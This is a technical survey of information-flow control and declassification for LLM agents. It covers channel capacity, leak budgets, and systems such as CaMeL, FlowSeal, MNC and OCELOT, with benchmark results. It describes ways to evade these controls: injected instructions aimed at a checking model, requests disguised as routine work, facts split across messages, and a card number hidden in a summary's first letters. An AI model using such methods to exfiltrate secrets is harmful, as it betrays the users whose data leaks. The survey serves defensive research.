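This is the same attack as the salary attack. The program violates delimited release if the payroll affects the summary. Sabelfeld and Myers's type system rejects the program even if the payroll has no effect, because the program updates `doc` before the declassification.

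That rule is hard for ordinary agents to satisfy because they add each file they open to the text that the model reads next. If `doc` stands for all of this working text, the agent updates it at almost every step, and the type system would reject nearly every summary.

### How much can one message carry?

It's possible to limit how much a summary reveals even if nobody can say what it reveals. A program that can send only $N$ different messages reveals at most $\log_2 N$ bits about its secrets with each message. This limit is called the message's capacity.

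*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) treats a call to a language model as a channel whose capacity ranges from zero, if the model ignores its input, to the full content of the input. According to *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), analyzing a program's code gives no useful information about the probabilities of a model's outputs. It proposes passing the model's output through an ordinary program that allows only a limited set of outputs.

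A random 16-digit card number contains $\log_2 10^{16}$, or about 53, bits. The table compares this with three kinds of message:

| Outbound message | Possible messages | Capacity | Messages needed to send the card number |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes or no | 2 | 1 bit | 54 |
| a choice among eight options | 8 | 3 bits | 18 |
| 100 tokens from a 50,000-word vocabulary | $50{,}000^{100}$ | about 1,560 bits | 1 |

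The 100-token text can hold 29 card numbers. If the sender and the receiver agree on a code, four tokens are enough for one number. Silence also conveys information, so an agent that may answer yes, answer no or send nothing has three possible outcomes and a capacity of about 1.6 bits.

Capacity is an upper limit on how much an output can reveal, and the actual leak may be smaller. *NIFuzz* (2025) gives the example of a small function with four possible outputs, which has a capacity of 2 bits but on average reveals only half a bit about the secret. Similarly, a 100-token summary can reveal less than its capacity, because most sequences of 100 tokens are gibberish that would never appear in a summary. An agent that always sends the same 100-token greeting reveals nothing.

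A low capacity doesn't make a message harmless, either. Whether a patient has HIV fits into one bit.

### Four conditions for a usable hatch

The first requirement is that the function be fixed. The owner has to choose the model, the prompt and the settings before the agent reads any untrusted text, and nothing the agent reads may change them. Replacing the model with a newer version changes the hatch even if the policy's wording stays the same, so someone has to review the hatch again.

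The hatch's inputs also need protection. The model should work from a stored copy of the document that the agent can't edit, and it should have access to no other secrets. Protecting the inputs is difficult if the document contains text written by strangers, as a mailbox does. If the model reads the whole mailbox at once, one email can make the model's answer depend on another email. If it reads each email separately, an attacker's email can affect only the answer about that email.

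A small set of possible outputs limits what an attacker gains when the other protections fail. Software outside the model has to enforce the limit, since an injected instruction may override a prompt that asks for a yes or a no. Constrained decoding can do this by ruling out every token that would lead to an answer outside the permitted format. Fides combines it with labels that rank a yes-or-no answer below a choice from a list, which ranks below free text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* calls its low-capacity outputs a kind of escape hatch.

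The text of the options must not depend on the secrets. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) observes that a choice among $N$ options carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, however much private material went into making it. This holds only if the recipient understands the options independently. For example, an agent that picks one of 40 half-hour meeting slots reveals at most about 5.3 bits about its owner's calendar. If the agent may add a reason in its own words, that limit no longer applies.

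Finally, someone has to count the uses, because 54 yes-or-no answers are enough to send a card number. Eisenach and colleagues propose two running totals for each kind of secret $K$, such as payroll data. One total, called ingress, counts the bytes of $K$ that the agent has read. The other, called egress, counts the bytes it has sent while holding information of that kind. The leak is at most the smaller total:

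$$\mathrm{leak}(K) \le \min(\mathrm{ingress}(K),\ \mathrm{egress}(K))$$

An agent that reads 64 bytes of payroll data and then sends two 50-byte messages has therefore leaked at most 64 bytes of that data. The inequality also shows that an owner can limit the leak by letting the agent read less, however long its messages are. Eisenach and colleagues have designed this accounting but not yet built it into their system. It depends on measuring every route into and out of the agent, including files the agent saves and later rereads.

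The question "Does this email ask for a meeting?" can meet all four conditions if a fixed model reads one stored email at a time and answers yes or no once for each. The hatch has at most two classes, so a reviewer knows the most it can reveal about each email, but still can't say exactly which emails will get a yes. Where that matters, ordinary code can instead answer a question about named fields, such as whether the calendar has an entry at three o'clock on Friday.

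### Messages that need free text

These conditions rule out much of what people want from an assistant. A colleague who asks for the gist of a report wants it in sentences, and an answer chosen from eight options may not be worth sending.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* reports how often agents need a model to handle text in AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks with simulated office, travel, banking and chat tools. In 38% to 90% of the tasks, depending on the environment, an agent can plan its steps in advance but needs a model to process untrusted text along the way. Some of these tasks may need only a date or a price from the text, so the figures may overstate the need for free-form messages. The tests also didn't include constrained decoding, so they don't show how many tasks would still work if the model could choose only from a small set of outputs.

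*MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which the application generates a limited set of possible disclosures for each task. When an agent schedules a meeting, these could be a full explanation of the owner's availability, a redacted summary, or just one free slot. The software picks the disclosure with the lowest estimated risk that still lets the recipient do the job. It also controls whether the recipient may forward or store the message, and one version keeps a budget for repeated disclosures.

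The risk estimate has to cover more than the words in a message. Xu, Fan and colleagues warn that deleting "medical" from a summary of someone's availability may not hide the reason for their absences. For example, a person who is unavailable on the same three mornings every week might be receiving dialysis. They also include 400 test cases that don't assume every task has a safe short answer. When the software finds no acceptable disclosure, it can pass the work to a trusted service, refuse, or ask the user.

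A defender of free text could add that nobody knows the partition of a human-written summary either. A hospital that lets a doctor summarize a patient's record relies on the doctor's judgment. If models leaked as little as careful people do, an owner might reasonably accept their summaries without a proof.

### Private details in model-written summaries

Hughes, Ma and Aletras (2024), in *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?*, compared how much personal information people and language models reveal when summarizing hospital records and refugee cases. The originals were anonymous, so the researchers inserted invented names, dates and other personal details. Two doctors then summarized 74 hospital records, aiming to keep these details private. Their summaries revealed 4% of the details about gender, through pronouns, and nothing from the other categories tested. GPT-4o's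 summaries revealed 8% of the details about gender and 12% of those about location, and Llama 3.3's revealed 26% of those about gender.

The results were better when human reviewers checked summaries from the two models that had leaked least. For 95 of 100 documents, the reviewers found no personal details from the source in either model's summary. But they disagreed about what counts as personal, for instance whether a summary may mention the illnesses of a patient's parents. One model also undid its redaction by listing what it had removed, including an age of 94 and the first name Annette.

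Annamalai and colleagues found higher rates when they checked Clio's summaries of their invented medical chats, before trying any attack. Between 39% and 73% of the summaries included the disease, depending on the model, although the models were instructed to leave out personally identifying information. A model could include the disease and still follow those instructions, because a disease alone doesn't identify anyone, but more than half of the summaries also included the person's gender, and up to 44% included their age.

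Both experiments used models well behind today's best, and newer ones may follow such instructions more reliably. But Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found a kind of leak that increased with model size. They gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second model then saw two stories and tried to pick the one whose writer had been given a particular word. It chose correctly up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though no story contained the secret word. When the word was "violin", one model described a stringed instrument with a warm amber glow.

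Telling the models to avoid anything associated with the word did not make the stories neutral. Asked to hide "patience", one model wrote about a man who throws plates and speeds down a highway. For most models, the reader now picked the wrong story so consistently that reversing its answers recovered much of the signal. The stronger instruction did make the exact word much harder to name. Readers with up to 20 guesses named it in 2 of 210 trials, down from 45.

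A story gives a model far more freedom than a summary does. When Holtzman and West asked for five-paragraph essays of similar length, only one of the five main models leaked detectably, and short jokes leaked nothing because the models often produced the same stock joke whatever the secret was. A summary's subject is also largely fixed, so it probably leaks less in this way than a story. The experiment is still a good reason to keep the payroll out of the model's input while it summarizes something else, since a filter that searches for the secret itself would have let every story through.

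Limiting the length of messages can reduce leaks while still allowing free text. *MedPriv-Bench* (2026) tested this on medical questions that a model answered with the help of retrieved documents. Limiting answers to 100 words reduced the leakage rate from 54.6% to 14.8%. These answers scored 4.53 for clinical usefulness, compared with 4.30 when the model had used one retrieved passage and 4.88 when it had used three. Raising the limit to 300 and then 500 words increased both usefulness and leakage.

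## What do agent systems with declassifiers release, and how much still leaks?

Because a free-form summary makes a poor escape hatch, researchers have used other components to decide what an agent may send. These components include ordinary code, a written policy, a person, a second language model and a list of prepared answers. For most of these systems, researchers have either proved a property weaker than delimited release or reported test results without a proof.

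### Short answers and typed values

Fides records the type of an answer, such as yes-or-no, in the answer's security label, so a policy can make exceptions for short answers. For example, a policy may let an agent act on a yes-or-no answer drawn from a stranger's email but not on a sentence from it, because the yes-or-no answer gives the stranger control of at most one bit. A policy about secrets can make the same exception.

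*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* proves that tracking labels in this way can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take one path that the agent might follow, meaning a fixed series of tool calls, and let $g$ be the effect of that path on the stored data. For any two sets of stored data, $d_1$ and $d_2$, the property requires

$$d_1 =_{low} d_2 \;\Longrightarrow\; g(d_1) =_{low} g(d_2)$$

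Explicit secrecy resembles noninterference, but it compares only runs that follow the same path. The program `if h then l := 1 else l := 0` therefore satisfies explicit secrecy, since each path writes a constant. Delimited release rejects the program unless an escape hatch permits the release of `h`.

An agent can satisfy explicit secrecy and still leak information through its choices. Suppose it reads a medical letter and then books an appointment at either the cancer clinic or the eye clinic. Neither booking copies anything from the letter, but anyone who sees which clinic the agent chose learns something about the diagnosis. The paper accepts this leak because noninterference would, in effect, forbid an agent to use any publicly visible tool once it had read a secret.

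The labels also don't record how many answers a value depends on. Joining a label with itself gives the same label, so a value computed from two yes-or-no answers still has the yes-or-no type, even though the two answers together may carry two bits. The 54th answer about a card number therefore has the same label as the first.

With suitable policies, Fides stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo. With the same kind of checks switched on for both, it also completed more tasks than a basic agent, on average 8% more when both used GPT-4o and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. These tests measure whether an attacker can take control of the agent, not how much its permitted answers reveal.

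Trusted code can also release values itself. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system in which a model may propose a value that it found in untrusted text, such as a file path in an error log. Trusted code then puts the path into a standard form, checks it against the current state of the project and ties it to one field of one kind of action. The path can fill the field for the file to edit, but not the field that records whether someone has approved the edit.

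Santos-Grueiro calls this declassification, but security researchers usually call it endorsement, because the danger is that untrusted text gains influence, not that a secret gets out. The mechanism could also protect secrets, because a release that can hold only a date or one of a few options can carry little information, and the field it goes into helps determine who receives it. The system safely completed 231 of 400 coding tasks, and no unauthorized value got through. Santos-Grueiro claims only that the gate enforces its policy if the record of what influenced each field is complete, not that the model satisfies noninterference.

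### Written policies that allow or deny

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads untrusted text and can only supply values for the program's variables. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, a Python policy checks the call and these records, then allows or denies the call.

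Declassification in CaMeL is therefore up to whoever writes the policies. Xie and Li (2026) point out in *OCELOT* that a policy can only release a field in full or withhold it. CaMeL's records also show where a value came from but not which calculation produced it. An average salary and a single salary from the same payroll file could have identical records, although an escape hatch for the average would permit only the average. Girrens and Wang (2026) add in *SPA* that CaMeL's guarantees depend on each hand-written policy being correct and complete.

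Girrens and Wang's own system has the model write a complete plan before any tool runs, then checks the plan for forbidden flows, including flows through its branches. This covers the choice between the two clinics, which explicit secrecy leaves out. The checks reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to zero but also reduced task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of that loss comes from legitimate tasks that require the agent to act on information from untrusted sources, which is unrelated to secrecy.

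In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) focus on what can happen after a denial. They prove that an agent can't make a blocked message permissible by reading more data, because each new piece of data can only add restrictions. A trusted component must instead approve one exact tool call, replace the data with a cleaned version, or assign a label to data that came without one.

The cleaning function, which Kravchenko and colleagues call a sanitizer, is the closest of these to an escape hatch because it is a fixed function whose result may go where the original may not. But APPA relies on the sanitizer being correct, so one that left names in a medical record would not violate any theorem. The main theorem guarantees that a message that fails its policy never leaves without a matching approval in the log. It doesn't limit what the approved message reveals, and Kravchenko and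 colleagues state that it is not a general noninterference result. In 1,320 test runs with the protection on, they observed no successful attack, and the agents kept between 64.2% and 91% utility.

APPA also handles tools that read and send data in one step. One of its test tools opens a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. A monitor that checks only what the agent has already read would allow the call, because the agent has not yet read the ledger. APPA instead works out what label the agent's data would have after the call, and blocks the call before the tool opens the ledger.

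### A summary that stays secret

The safest answer to "may a summary leave?" is to treat the summary as being just as secret as the document. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, do this with a type system. Their agent doesn't call tools directly but writes programs in Scala, and every secret in those programs arrives inside a container of type `Classified`. A program can work on the contents only through this operation:

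```
def map[U](f: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

Here `T -> U` is the type of pure functions, which turn a `T` into a `U` without side effects such as writing a file or sending a web request. The function's result goes straight back into a container, so if `secret` is a classified report, `secret.map(summarize)` is a classified summary. Taking the summary out of its container requires a permission that the agent doesn't have, though a user with clearance might.

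In delimited release terms, this is a program with no escape hatches, so it must satisfy noninterference. The compiler checks the rule before the program runs, so the protection doesn't depend on which inputs were tested. It holds even if the model that writes the programs is malicious. It does depend on the compiler, the library and the separate model that writes the summaries. That model must not retain information from one request while answering another.

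Errors can reveal information about a secret. If a function divides by a secret number, the program fails when that number is 0, and the agent would notice. The system therefore catches errors and turns them into ordinary values, which can stay inside the container. But a pure function may also run forever, so an agent could still learn something from a program that hangs, as an observer can under delimited release.

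Odersky and colleagues report that agents could write programs in this style with no significant loss in task performance. The approach suits a lawyer who wants an agent to compare classified contracts and is allowed to read the result. It doesn't help the assistant that posts a summary to a team chat, because someone still has to decide whether the team may see it. The agent's main model also never receives the summary, so its next step can't depend on what the summary contains.

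### A person who approves one exact message

In *Agent libOS*, when an agent tries to send sensitive data to a recipient who isn't normally cleared for it, the runtime may ask a person to approve that one message. The approval covers only the exact content, the recipient and the current versions of the source files, and it can be used once, before a deadline. If the connection breaks and the runtime can't determine whether the message was sent, it treats the approval as used.

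The approval doesn't change the label on the data, so sending the same text again requires a new approval. Each recipient also has a maximum level of sensitivity that no approval can exceed. These rules stop an attacker from changing the text or the recipient after a person has agreed.

A person's approval of a single message is hard to express as an escape hatch, because delimited release compares what the program sends for different secrets, and the person sees only the message for the actual secret. For example, a summary whose first letters spell a card number looks harmless. Comparing it with the summary the same agent would have written for a different card number would reveal the leak, but the person isn't shown that second summary.

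*Agent libOS* disclaims a general noninterference theorem. Its main evaluation of the runtime found no unauthorized effects or wrongful denials across 33 tasks. This is evidence that the runtime enforces approvals, but not that people give them wisely. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* warns that frequent confirmation requests lead to fatigue, and a tired reviewer may approve any request.

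### A second model as judge

A language model can review messages without fatigue. However, *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows that using the agent's own model as the reviewer fails, because the person trying to get the data also writes much of the conversation the model is judging. In the paper's attacks, the attacker disguises a request for private data as routine work, infers the data from what the agent leaves alone, or divides it between two channels. These attacks obtained 43.8% to 75.6% of the sensitive items despite an elaborate prompt telling the agent to verify consent, compared with at most 3.0% for earlier attacks on the same prompt.

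The FlowSeal defense takes the release decision away from the agent. Ordinary code intercepts every attempt to write or share something. If the agent has read protected records and the recipient isn't on a trusted list, the code calls a separate model, which receives only the protected records and the proposed text. That model returns "safe" or "blocked" without an explanation, because an explanation might leak protected information.

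A theorem about FlowSeal shows that nothing derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorized recipient unless the checking model wrongly classifies a message as safe. The proof covers the code that sends every message through the check, but how often the check fails has to be measured. Over eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of five prompt-based defenses. That defense leaked 13.3% to 54.7% of the sensitive items under the three new attacks.

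Shim and colleagues also replaced the checking model with a fixed answer, using the attack that imitates routine work:

| Answer for unknown recipients | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| decided by the checking model | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| always "blocked" | 1.3% | 0% |
| always "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The first two leak rates differ by only a few runs. Nearly all of the system's usefulness, and much of its protection, therefore depends on the decisions of a model that has no proven guarantees.

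The checking model is instructed to block any text that reveals, confirms, denies or summarizes a protected record, which is close to noninterference. Even an average or a one-line summary ought to fail. The agent needs the owner's consent to release part of a record. When the researchers had owners agree to every legitimate request, the agent released only 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under the other defenses they tested. They attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often. Withholding two-thirds of what it is allowed to send also makes it easier for the system to achieve a low leak rate.

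The checking model fails mostly on paraphrases. It also checks each message separately, and Shim and colleagues suggest that an attacker might spread one fact over several harmless-looking messages. They didn't test prompt injection, although an attacker who can influence the proposed text might put instructions for the checking model in it. On real Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage under one attack was 34.7% with an earlier defense and zero with FlowSeal, but that test counted only facts that appeared word for word.

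### A choice from prepared answers

MNC, the system in which the application supplies the possible disclosures for each task, doesn't need to judge arbitrary text. Xu, Fan and colleagues tested it on 200 scenarios with each of three small open models. They measured how much better an attacker could guess a secret after seeing the agents' internal messages as well as their public result:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with internal messages} - \text{accuracy with public result only}$$

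They tried five attackers and reported the highest gain. The "text declassifier" in this table rewrites each message as a short statement but has no control over what happens to it afterwards:

| System | Tasks completed | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|
| agents share everything | 37.3% | 0.326 |
| text declassifier | 32.5% | 0.063 |
| MNC | 56.7% | 0.035 |
| MNC with a budget | 47.3% | 0.026 |
| MNC with a budget and a trusted service | 37.8% | 0.017 |

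Most of the privacy gain comes from sending short messages in a fixed form. A simpler system that always sent a short receipt also gained 0.035. MNC completed more tasks than agents that shared everything, so for these models shorter messages were also easier to use.

MNC and the text declassifier differ more in what happens after delivery. Xu and colleagues gave both identical text to send, then attempted uses that the policy forbade, such as forwarding the text, storing it permanently or reading it after it had expired. With the text declassifier, 99.9% of these attempts succeeded. With MNC, 0.4% did, and 99.6% of legitimate deliveries still went through. Delimited release covers part of this, since it forbids passing a value released to staff on to the public. But it can't express expiry, because it compares only the beginning and end of a run. MNC can enforce its restrictions only on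 channels that its monitor controls, so it can't stop a recipient from copying the text by hand.

The version with a budget adds up the estimated risk of successive disclosures and stops at a limit, $B$. The units come from a calibrated risk score and are not bits:

| Budget $B$ | Tasks completed | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.1% | 0.012 |
| 0.2 | 49.2% | 0.021 |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 0.035 |
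| 1.0 | 56.7% | 0.048 |
| 2.0 | 56.5% | 0.062 |

Beyond a budget of 1.0, the agents leak more without completing more tasks. Small differences between these results are weak evidence. The budgeted version in the earlier comparison completed fewer tasks and leaked more than the 0.2 setting.

A list of prepared answers works badly when the recipient needs something that depends on the private details. In the 400 test cases of this kind, agents that shared everything completed 86.5% of tasks and exposed forbidden information in 58.4% of cases. MNC reduced exposure to 4.2% but completed only 68.4% of tasks. Adding a budget and a trusted service that could do the private calculation raised completion to 80.4% and reduced exposure to 1.6%. The agents handed 41.6% of cases to that service, so the result assumes a suitable one exists.

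MNC has no theorem that limits what its messages reveal. Xu and colleagues describe their results as specific to their benchmarks and attackers. They also note that their comparisons don't show that MNC is better than Fides, since they tested only simplified stand-ins for systems of that kind.

### Budgets in bits

A running total of leakage can account for repeated releases, which a label cannot do. OCELOT, Xie and Li's system, measures each release much as Smith's min-entropy leakage does, but for the message actually sent rather than as an average over possible messages. A gain of 4 bits makes an observer's best guess at the secret 16 times as likely to be right.

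OCELOT sits on the user's computer between the agent and everyone else, including the company that runs the agent's model. For each message, a small local model marks the sensitive parts and proposes to keep, coarsen, replace or remove them. Ordinary code checks the proposal, looks up a cost for each part in a table, and multiplies the total for recipients that the user trusts less. It refuses any release that would take the sum over the budget:

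$$\mathrm{cost}_1 + \mathrm{cost}_2 + \cdots + \mathrm{cost}_k \;\le\; B$$

This inequality is OCELOT's theorem, and it holds no matter what any language model does, because ordinary code does the arithmetic. If the local model leaves a required field unmarked or labels it badly, the code treats that field as maximally sensitive. An attacker who confuses the local model should therefore mostly make OCELOT withhold too much.

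The theorem limits only the total recorded leakage, so it holds even if the recorded values are lower than the actual leaks. Xie and Li illustrate the method with an agent that gives an airline a passenger's name, recorded as 1.2 bits, and date of birth, recorded as 1.4 bits, out of a budget of 4 bits. These are placeholder values, and 1.4 bits is far too low a limit on what the airline learns from the date of birth. If every day in an 80-year span was equally likely beforehand, learning the exact date gives the airline almost 15 bits of information.

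Xie and Li set the actual leakage values by measuring how well language models could infer secrets from test messages, then checked these values against two stronger models. The recorded value was high enough for 92.1% of releases, short of their 95% target. Adding a safety margin raised this to 95.3%.

On their main benchmark, they compared OCELOT with CaMeL and with AGENTDAM, which estimates leakage but doesn't limit it:

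| System | Average leakage (bits) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| OCELOT | 0.31 | 91.3% |
| CaMeL | 0.52 | 62.3% |
| AGENTDAM | 2.84 | 89.8% |

CaMeL leaks little because it denies so much, while OCELOT can often send a less precise version. But Xie and Li generated this benchmark from the same rules that determine OCELOT's costs and how its local model is trained. On 200 tasks that people wrote and labeled independently, OCELOT's leakage rose to 0.61 bits and its completion rate fell to 85.4%. The leakage figures also exclude recipients that need the data for their job, such as the airline.

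An escape hatch specifies which information may be released, while a budget limits how many bits may be released. A hatch for the average salary permits only that average, however many bits it contains, but a budget of 4 bits alone permits any fact that fits within it, including a sensitive diagnosis. OCELOT therefore also needs people to write rules about which fields each recipient may have. For agents that publish statistics about many people, the survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) still lists accounting for differential privacy across a whole session as an open problem.

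A budget also needs to be strict from the start. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed 970 runs of multi-agent systems and found that longer runs disclosed more in total. However, 62.2% of first-time disclosures came between the first and third turns. Requests for an agent to confirm something had a disclosure rate of 25.9%, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% for other kinds of turn. Some secrets came out only in tool arguments or stored notes, which an audit of the agents' messages would miss.

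### Comparing two runs of an agent

Checking a reply for forbidden words is a poor test of these systems because a reply can reveal a fact indirectly. *InferPriv* (2026) uses a method that resembles the definition of delimited release. It gives an assistant a routine task with a sensitive fact about the user in its memory, and compares the reply with one from a control that lacks the fact. The difference shows how much more a recipient can infer from the reply when the assistant knows the fact. Replies leaked far more through indirect cues than through direct statements. Instructing the assistant to protect privacy reduced both kinds of leak but didn't eliminate the indirect kind.

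A tester could add an escape hatch to such a comparison by keeping the permitted fact the same and changing everything else. Suppose a scheduling agent may reveal one free slot. The user is free on Thursday at three in both runs, but their appointments are for dialysis in one run and a gym class in the other. If recipients can tell the two sets of replies apart more often than by chance, the agent reveals more than the slot. If they can't, the test still doesn't prove that the agent reveals only the slot, because the definition covers every pair of calendars with the same free slot and a test can try only a few.
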